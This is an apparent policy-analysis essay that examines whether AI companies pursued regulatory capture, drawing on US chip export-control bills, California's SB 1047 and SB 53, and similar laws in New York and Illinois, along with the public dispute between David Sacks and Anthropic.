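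If Foster's account is right, this is better evidence of attempted corrosive capture than most of what either side offers about AI companies, because it includes a private admission that contrasts with a public objection. The association might still have had honest doubts about deploying the system worldwide, and trade groups also represent members less capable than Nvidia.

Three makers of location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill and acknowledged that they would benefit from it. They resemble Yandle's bootleggers, except that the bill would give them customers without shutting out their competitors.

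Nvidia then changed its position under pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier said there was "no evidence" that anyone was diverting its chips (quoted by the Center for AI Safety). On 30 November 2026, shortly before Huang was due to face congressional hearings, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies to verify the identity and location of people using its chips (Stepansky, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*). On 3 December, Huang told senators that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

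Nvidia's tracking program could become a barrier for smaller chipmakers if the Commerce Department accepted it as the standard, because they might have to build an equivalent or license Nvidia's. Nobody has shown that Nvidia intends this. Commerce could reduce the risk by accepting several tracking methods.

*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach the bill and two export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the banking committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) said the next day that his was the last approval the sponsors needed. The Chip Security Act was not yet law,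 but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

### Export controls and the rivals they exclude

The other two bills would deny access to hardware. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of foreign chipmaking machines. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists all three bills, but a company could easily support one and oppose another.

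Export controls exclude rivals, so an American AI company that asks for them is open to the charge. In April 2025 Anthropic backed a Biden administration rule limiting chip sales country by country. It asked for a lower cap on the chips that buyers in many countries could get without a licence, and for more money for enforcement. It described smugglers hiding chips in a fake baby bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia called these stories "tall tales" and said that America could not "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

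Anthropic stood to gain if Chinese developers had fewer chips, and Nvidia stood to lose sales. Even under the existing controls, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in one recent quarter, according to Faisal. Huang's later admission about smuggling supports Anthropic's general claim. The US government introduced the controls five months before Anthropic released its first chatbot, so they did not begin as protection for Anthropic's products.

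Eric Miller's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026) calls export controls one of three "pillars" of Anthropic's possible regulatory capture. As evidence, Miller says the controls pushed China to invest in its own chips, creating a fierce competitor for American chipmakers. That may be a good argument against the controls, but it does not show that they protect Anthropic. If China's chips become good enough, Anthropic's Chinese rivals will have all the computing power they need.

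A better example for the critics is the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft and Anthropic, which both buy very large numbers of chips, supported it. It would also have helped American start-ups. Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove it from that year's defence bill. Senator Jim Banks told Huang at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million on the effort.

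OpenAI went further in its March 2025 advice to the White House on a national AI plan. It called the Chinese company DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that countries wanting the freest access to American chips should ban Chinese equipment and models that threatened privacy or security. Two months earlier, DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled OpenAI's best at a much lower price. OpenAI later said it was not trying to stop people from using models like DeepSeek's, and that it wanted more countries to have American chips as long as their data centres did not rely on risky Chinese technology.

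The security argument has some merit, since DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to China. But DeepSeek also published its models' weights, and a company can run them on its own servers without sending data to China. Banning only the app would have addressed the privacy risk and left the competing open-weight models available. OpenAI suggested a ban that could also cover models, so its proposal fits Stigler's description of an industry seeking action against substitute products. The weights might contain hidden, deliberate flaws, but testing them would be a narrower remedy than a ban.

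Measures aimed at China can hurt American start-ups, since many build products on free Chinese models. If export controls slow the development of those models, the start-ups will depend more on American suppliers. A government might reasonably accept that harm to protect national security.

| Measure | What officials would learn | Who would lose access |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting under the 2023 order | Large training runs, test results and clusters | Nobody |
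| Cloud customer checks | Which foreign customers train large models | Resellers that do not report |
| Chip Security Act | Where exported chips are | Nobody directly |
| AI Overwatch Act | Nothing new about who holds chips | Buyers in China and other countries of concern |
| OpenAI's 2025 suggestion | Nothing new about who holds chips | Chinese suppliers, in countries that adopt the ban |

Location tracking would help enforce the export ban, so it would disadvantage a Chinese developer that relies on smuggled chips. But the developer would lose its chips because of the ban, which exists with or without tracking. A legislator could support location tracking and still think the ban is too broad.

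### Whether monitoring leads to control

Critics of monitoring can point to its supporters' plans. *Frontier AI Regulation* described compulsory reporting as an early measure and licences as a possible later one. Commerce's proposed rule would have set up much of what a licensing agency needs, including a threshold, a list of developers and six months' notice of each large run. The department also said it wanted the information partly to decide whether "action is needed" to make models safe. The government could have turned this into licensing just by requiring companies to wait for approval.

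The history of the chip bill supports the same worry. Before the House bill appeared, Foster planned to require tracking and to stop chips from booting up if their owners lacked a proper export licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. A government that can stop a chip from starting controls who may use it. The draft that CSIS describes postpones other intrusive measures, such as slowing chips remotely, until after a feasibility study, so they remain possible. Once companies have built the reporting systems, adding a restriction is easier, so opponents may find it harder to stop.

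There are good replies to this. The Defense Production Act power that Commerce used let it demand reports and inspect records, but not forbid a training run. To do that, it would have needed another power, and critics could have fought its use. The 2023 reporting duty did not survive a change of president. Federal officials began to control model releases in 2026, more than a year after the duty ended, so they evidently did not need it. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes even the June 2026 executive order as seeking "visibility" into advanced systems without an approval process.

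Information can also weaken the case for control. The 2024 study of open-weight models could have recommended restrictions but did not. A government that does not know which developers are running which tests on frontier models may well respond to an accident with a broader ban than it would otherwise have imposed.

The risk matters only to the extent that monitoring makes control more likely. Suppose a bad licensing system would do the public 100 units of harm, and reporting raises its chance from 20 to 25 percent. Reporting then adds 5 units of expected harm, and is worthwhile if the information is worth more than that plus the burden of the paperwork. Nobody has measured these probabilities. Someone who thinks legislators nearly always extend a power once they have it will use a much larger figure than 5.

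The figure should probably be larger for chips than for reports. Trump ended the reporting duty with a signature, but software installed in chips around the world may remain after the law changes. The draft bill prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process, which helps as long as Congress keeps that clause. Commerce could also rely on inspections, which would put nothing in the chips that a later government could adapt to disable them.

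## California's vetoed safety bill of 2024, SB 1047

In February 2024, three months after Biden's order, state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047, a California bill that went well beyond reporting requirements. It would have required developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophes and submit to audits. It would also have forbidden them to release a model that was too dangerous, and exposed careless developers to lawsuits. The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

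Investors called the bill regulatory capture while legislators were still amending it. The charge is easier to check here than in most cases, because the bill's full text is available and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic took positions on it.

### What the final bill required

The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It also covered a fine-tuned version of such a model, one trained further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would rise only with inflation.

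Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a safety plan describing how it would test the model. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

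Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours, and operators of large computing clusters to verify the identities of their biggest customers. It also provided for a public computing cluster, partly to help start-ups and academics, but only if the legislature later funded it.

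The attorney general could have sued a developer for up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. These penalties would have applied only if the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### Who could have stopped a release

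Most of these duties were monitoring measures. Even the audit mainly provided information, since a developer had to commission one but did not have to follow its recommendations.

SB 1047 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged that risk themselves, without official approval, and their first statement of compliance would not have been due until 30 days after release. But the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction even before any harm occurred. The bill would therefore have created a centralized power to block particular models, but it would not have required developers to get a licence.

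Earlier drafts came closer to a licensing regime. The early June text would have barred a developer from starting to train a model if the risk was unreasonable. Later that month, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that, from 2028, no developer could release a covered model without a certificate from an auditor accredited by a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. In its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the committee insisted that this was not "a state-sponsored licensing regime". But it was close to one, because a developer would have needed someone else's permission to release its model.

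The final bill dropped the certificate. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division. They gave its main duties to an existing agency, under a board of nine. The board had one seat for someone from the AI industry and one for someone from the open-source community, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

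The bill did leave the incumbents another way to influence the rules. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how its safety plan compared with those of developers with similarly powerful models. Those developers were the leading companies, so their practices would have helped to set the legal standard. A newcomer might have lost a case for doing less than Google did, or the leaders might have kept the standard low by all doing very little.

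### The investors' case

Anjney Midha, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made the accusation most directly. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published on 19 June, he argued that large companies with "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" would shape the bill's definitions, while start-ups and academics would be left out. "It's just blatant regulatory capture," he said.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised an open letter from founders the same month. The founders warned that the bill could hamper open-source AI and "undermine competition", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024). Andrew Ng, in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, called the bill an attack on open source and said its requirements were unclear. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose start-up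 had been backed by Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in Fortune that August that the bill would hurt academic research and punish developers for what other people did with their models.

Wiener answered the two investment firms on 1 July, in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). On 2 August a16z (2024) sent him a 14-page reply. Some of the firms' claims were wrong when they made them, and amendments dealt with others:

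| Claim | Text at the time | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse (Y Combinator) | Wrong: perjury required a knowingly false statement | No perjury penalty |
| Developers must prove that nobody could misuse a model (Midha) | Wrong: "reasonable assurance", defined as less than certainty | "Reasonable care" |
| The shutdown duty covers models outside the developer's control (a16z) | Right about the wording, though copies outside its control were exempt | Only models the developer controls |
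| Fine-tuning counts whatever it costs (a16z) | Right, above 3 × 10^25 operations | Must also cost over $10 million |
| Anyone who modifies a covered model is subject to the law (a16z) | Wrong: only those who fine-tuned above the threshold | Still wrong |

The perjury complaint was stronger than Y Combinator's version of it. a16z largely accepted that an honest mistake is not perjury, but pointed out that executives would have had to swear to estimates of very uncertain risks. Lawyers would probably have told them to list every danger they could think of, making the statements less useful.

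### Whether start-ups would have been covered

Midha also argued that the compute threshold would soon cover small developers, because computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve. But cheaper computing would have had the opposite effect, taking models out of the law, because a model was covered only if it exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. At the chip prices used earlier for Biden's order, a run of 10^26 operations cost between $140 million and $280 million. If that cost halved every two and a half years, it would have fallen below $100 million within about one to four years. Better algorithms would also have helped start-ups, by letting them match a covered model with less computation.

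R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* objected that a competitor could train a model six months after the leader and face no regulation at all, which it called "nonsensical". That may be a good objection to the bill as a safety measure, but a rule that applies to the leader and exempts the followers favors later entrants rather than keeping them out.

a16z replied that even early-stage start-ups routinely had training costs above $100 million. Its evidence was that several had raised more than that from investors, but a start-up may spend that money on several models, and on salaries. The firm also said that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. These were GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. All three belonged to incumbents, who had trained them from scratch, so the fine-tuning threshold did not apply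 to them.

The letter was right that more models would cross the main threshold as companies spent more, and it cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. But any start-up that crossed that threshold would have spent over $100 million on a single model. If compliance had cost it $2 million, as in the earlier example of fixed costs, that would have added at most 2 percent to its training bill. The share could have been higher for a start-up that fine-tuned a covered model, because the final bill's dollar threshold for fine-tuning was only $10 million.

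The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, made a narrower argument about entrenchment, which the Assembly committee quoted. It said the bill favoured the largest incumbents' models and "derivative" models built on them over models that newcomers trained themselves. This was a reasonable reading of the early June text, which exempted derivatives from most duties. A start-up could have avoided those duties by fine-tuning an incumbent's model instead of training its own. The final bill kept some of this incentive, but only for start-ups that could afford a $100 million training run.

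### Liability for other people's changes

The most serious capture argument concerned open-weight models. Midha compared holding developers responsible for modified models to holding carmakers liable for accidents in cars that drivers had altered. Y Combinator thought the testing and shutdown requirements could amount to a ban on open-source AI.

The June text would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could "cause or enable" a critical harm. Derivatives included copies that strangers had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, so the developer would have been responsible for some changes it could neither see nor prevent.

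The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of a model under that rule. It cited a leak indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth as much text. A user could therefore have changed a model substantially while staying far below the threshold at which responsibility passed to them.

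The August amendments narrowed this liability. The model had to "materially enable" the harm, and the developer only had to take reasonable care. Calvin said that a developer would not be liable if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Even so, the final bill would have restricted open-weight developers more than closed ones, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. If a model without safeguards could have helped someone kill thousands of people, its developer might still have been able to sell filtered access to it but could not have published the weights.

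That would have ended some open-weight releases, but not the practice as a whole. The coalition letter conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". That prediction is hard to reconcile with the letter's complaint about the competitor who trains a model six months later, since that competitor could publish the weights.

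The companies most exposed were those that published the most powerful models. In 2024 this chiefly meant Meta, an incumbent, but start-ups that built on Meta's free models would also have suffered if Meta had withheld one. Nobody knows how often that would have happened, because it depended on what courts considered an unreasonable risk, and that uncertainty could itself have discouraged releases. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the aim of responsible development but wrote to Wiener on 8 August asking for changes so that the bill would not harm the open-source community.

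### Where the companies stood

| Who | When in 2024 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta | By late August | Concerns in letters to Wiener; Meta said the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development |
| OpenAI | August | Opposed; wanted federal regulation instead |
| Anthropic | July | Would support the bill if legislators amended it |
| Anthropic | 21 August | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs, but "not certain" |
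| California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups | 23 August | Strongly opposed, even after the amendments |
| Elon Musk | 26 August | California "should probably pass" it |

The positions of Google, Meta and OpenAI come from a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and Musk's from Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024).

Google, Meta and OpenAI, three of the four incumbents, opposed SB 1047, though they should have supported it if they wanted protection from newcomers. Fortune (2024) noted that the three had already promised the Biden administration that they would manage the risks of their models, and that the bill would have added legal obligations. Much of the required work should therefore have been easy for them, while a rival without a safety team would have had to catch up. Since they opposed the bill anyway, they probably cared more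 about avoiding lawsuits and keeping their promises voluntary than about burdening rivals.

Anthropic's record is more mixed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reports that in July Anthropic asked legislators to abolish the Frontier Model Division, drop the checks on cloud customers, remove the references to perjury, and limit penalties to cases of harm or imminent risk. All of these changes would have weakened the bill. A company that wanted a gatekeeper would have defended the Division, which was the body most likely to become one. Legislators accepted many of Anthropic's requests but kept the customer checks.

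This looks more like corrosive capture than an attempt to create a barrier to entry, but it is not clearly either. Investors had objected to the Division and the perjury penalty too, and Anthropic argued openly that the science of AI safety was too young for such rigid rules. The changes may also have left the public no worse off.

Anthropic did have something to gain. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom in its letter of 21 August that it, Google and OpenAI already had safety plans like those the bill required, while other companies had none or had been vague about theirs. The bill would have imposed a cost on those competitors that Anthropic already bore. But Anthropic also said the bill largely exempted smaller companies, so the competitors affected would have been large ones.

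Musk's motives are harder to judge. Axios pointed out that he had called for a pause on AI development in 2023 while his own AI work continued. But any model his company xAI trained above the bill's thresholds would have had to meet the same requirements.

a16z's own arguments changed in a revealing way. In June, Midha predicted that big companies would turn the law to their advantage. In August, the firm told Wiener that his bill had raised concerns among "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". If that was true, most of the companies with armies of lobbyists were on a16z's side. a16z also had interests of its own, with investments in nearly 100 AI companies. Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, later described the firm's campaign against the bill as a "winning crusade".

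### Whether a firm can oppose a rule that helps it

A defender of the capture charge can reply that a company may oppose a bill and still benefit from its effect on rivals. Suppose a rule costs an incumbent $20 million but drives out a challenger whose customers bring the incumbent $15 million in profit. The incumbent loses $5 million overall, so it opposes the rule even though the rule removes a rival. The companies' opposition to SB 1047 is therefore strong evidence against the claim about motive, but much weaker evidence against the claim about effects. The bill's text is better evidence on effects. It exempted anyone who spent less than $100 million on training a new model, or less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one, but it put open-weight developers above those thresholds at a disadvantage.

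Another version of the reply is that the companies opposed this bill because they hoped for a federal law they could shape more easily. OpenAI did say that the federal government should regulate AI, and a later campaign for a federal licence would have supported the barrier theory. Instead, Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that prior approval would be disastrous. Congress had passed no comparable law, so asking California to wait for one meant asking for no binding rule, at least for a while. Anthropic supported the state bill partly because it doubted that Congress would act in time.

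This kind of reply has a limit. If a company's support for a bill shows that it wants a barrier, and its opposition shows that it is hiding the same wish, then nothing the company does could count against the charge. The accuser needs to say in advance which rule the company wants and what the company would do to get it. Midha at least predicted who would benefit, but most of the supposed beneficiaries did not want the bill.

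### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) raised different objections in his veto message. He wrote that by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

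The first objection had some force. Even if the state agency had lowered the compute threshold, the $100 million condition would have exempted a dangerous model that cost $50 million to train. But that condition also protected start-ups. A law that followed Newsom's reasoning might have covered many more small developers, the outcome the investors said they feared. His message did not mention start-ups or open source.

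Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and said a state law might be justified if Congress did nothing. But he wanted any such law to be based on more evidence about what AI systems could do.

The bill's supporters saw the veto as a victory for the industry. Economic Security California Action, another of the bill's sponsors, said in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024) that Newsom had forfeited the country's best chance of responsible rules. The industry fought the bill hard, and its lobbying may well have changed his decision, but his veto message gives no direct evidence of that. Newsom had objected to singling out the largest models, but a year later he signed SB 53, a disclosure law that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations.

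## California's 2025 disclosure law and the accusation against Anthropic

On 29 September 2025, a year to the day after he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Scott Wiener. It requires the largest AI developers to describe their safety work publicly and report serious accidents, but gives nobody the power to stop a release. Anthropic was the only major laboratory to endorse it before it passed. Two weeks after the signing, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

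Sacks was attacking Anthropic's support for California's disclosure law, whose text was public, whereas the critics of 2023 had to guess what a licensing law would contain.

### What SB 53 requires

The law applies to two groups of developers, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, gross revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

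Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what it does about the risk, whether it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The law sets no minimum standard of safety, so a company could comply by describing a weak method and following it.

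Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. A smaller developer's report has to include only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.

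All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. They may not punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

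The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. A smaller developer that never published its seven facts would break the law without risking that penalty. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million about every 17 hours. Anthropic reported revenue that October at an annual rate of $7 billion, or $1 million about every 75 minutes. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation would have started at $10 million.

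### How the bill got weaker

After the 2024 veto, Newsom asked a working group to study how to regulate frontier models. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up had backing from Andreessen Horowitz, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener based SB 53 on it.

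Legislators then narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They dropped the yearly outside audits that would have started in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

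Several of these changes matched what the software industry had asked for. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members included OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, called the audits premature in a letter dated 21 August, *Senate Bill 53* (2025). It also complained that a company would have to report an incident if a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to a model's weights.

The final law requires developers to report unauthorised access to the weights, or theft of them, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. This deals with the clerical error, but it also means that a developer whose best model has been copied by foreign spies may not have to tell California until someone is hurt. Legislators could have exempted harmless staff mistakes and kept the duty to report theft. Their choice looks like corrosive capture on a small scale, although several groups were pressing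 for changes and the record does not show whose objection legislators were answering. The Business Software Alliance was still listed as an opponent on 9 September. Not every change helped the industry, since the July draft had counted only incidents that hurt more than 100 people.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law. The earlier version covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amendment replaced that spending threshold with California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

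Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. It was the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company substantially followed its framework. The audit requirement begins in 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

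| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier duties apply above | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Official approval before release | No | No | No |

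New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to evaluate large developers. Illinois charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its law. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators amended SB 315 to address concerns from Anthropic and others about auditors' qualifications, audit content and the protection of company secrets. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bill, while trade groups criticised it.

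Undergoing an audit is a heavier burden than publishing a web page. A challenger that passes $500 million in revenue may have only three months to hire an auditor, while its older rivals already have one. But it can keep releasing models whatever the auditor finds.

### The exchange of October 2025

The quarrel started with a speech that Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave at a conference in Berkeley and published on 13 October. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared people thinking about AI to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark said, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature". He said he was "deeply afraid", partly because AI systems had begun to write some of the code used to build their successors.

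Clark's policy request was mild by comparison. He urged people anxious about AI to demand information from companies like his, including data on jobs and children's safety, and did not ask for licences. Of AI systems with the wrong goals, he said, "Force us to publish details on this." But he also predicted that there would "surely be some crisis", and said that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things". Someone who already distrusted Anthropic could read that as a plan to use fear to get stricter rules later.

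Sacks replied on X the next day, accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering and calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex" that he said was using its influence in California to make laws for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

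The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing". He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone, and compared a published safety report to the label on food or medicine. He also wanted to avoid the kind of panicked reaction that he believed had held back nuclear power.

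A week later LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it. Sacks responded that the real issue was Anthropic's desire to "backdoor Woke AI" and other regulation through Democratic states such as California, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. This new complaint accuses Anthropic of political bias rather than of shutting out rivals, and SB 53 does not regulate the political content of a model's answers.

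Anthropic's chief executive replied on 21 October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He added that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us". That answers only part of the charge, because a company seeking a barrier to entry would want to stop competitors that train their own frontier models, not customers that build products such as accounting tools on Anthropic's models.

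Sacks was still repeating the charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

### Whether Anthropic caused the state laws

Anthropic did influence SB 53. Legislators first added a revenue threshold in July 2025 to spare smaller start-ups. If that was the exemption Amodei meant, the company was helping to shape the bill well before endorsing it. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, four days before the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7. The endorsement may also have made it easier for Newsom to sign, because he could point to a leading developer that wanted the law.

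"Principally responsible" is much too strong, though. Wiener had already written a tougher bill in 2024, which Anthropic helped to weaken and then supported only tentatively. Three campaign groups sponsored SB 53. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) lists supporters including the state's main union federation, the iron workers and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. These groups already had their own reasons to distrust large technology companies.

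Anthropic at first criticized New York's RAISE Act. TechCrunch reported in June 2025 that Clark thought it was too broad and might pose a risk to smaller companies. Anthropic's opponents made the same main argument, so it seems unlikely that the company was orchestrating a wave of state laws.

The wider "frenzy" of state lawmaking mostly concerned other subjects. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures adopted by 38 states in 2025, many of them on subjects such as deepfakes, government use of AI and chatbots. Colorado had passed its law on discrimination by automated systems in 2024. Sacks could more fairly have blamed Anthropic for opposing the proposed ten-year suspension of state AI laws, which would have blocked SB 53. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that proposal, so many others had their own objections to it.

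One fact does support the accusers. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group whose report became the basis of SB 53, later agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Wei and colleagues list jobs for former officials and advisers among the mechanisms of influence. However, Cuéllar shared the leadership with Li, whose business ties were to the other side, and his later job does not show that he had it in mind while writing the report. A waiting period would still prevent this sort of move.

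### What start-ups would have to do

Most start-ups have no obligations under SB 53. The law does not cover companies that train models with fewer than 10^26 operations, an amount of computing that cost at least $140 million at late-2023 prices. It also appears not to cover a company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model, because the definition counts the computing power that the company itself used. SB 1047 would have covered some of these fine-tuning companies once they spent $10 million on fine-tuning.

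A start-up that trains a frontier model has to publish the seven facts, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so Amodei was slightly wrong to say that the law applied "only" to the very largest companies. But these duties are light, and they stay light for a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue. This is a strange gap for safety, since such a laboratory could train a model as dangerous as Anthropic's. It is also the opposite of what an incumbent worried about new rivals would want.

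Open-weight developers can comply too, because the law does not require them to control copies of a model or be able to shut it down. Those requirements alarmed them most in 2024.

The Senate analysis estimates the state's costs but not the developers'. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. A company just above the revenue threshold would have to spend $5 million a year on compliance to reach 1 percent of its revenue. That seems unlikely, because the company writes its own framework and can keep it short.

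In the same document, the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill's "extensive protocols" would heavily burden start-ups. It objected partly to a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which is not in the final law. That law requires a safety framework only from companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

There is a better case that Anthropic gained an advantage over its large rivals. In endorsing the bill, Anthropic (2025) said that the requirements would formalise what it and several other laboratories already did. It warned that without a law, developers might cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic had the same commercial interest in preventing this as it had with SB 1047, and the competitors were again large companies like OpenAI, Google and Meta.

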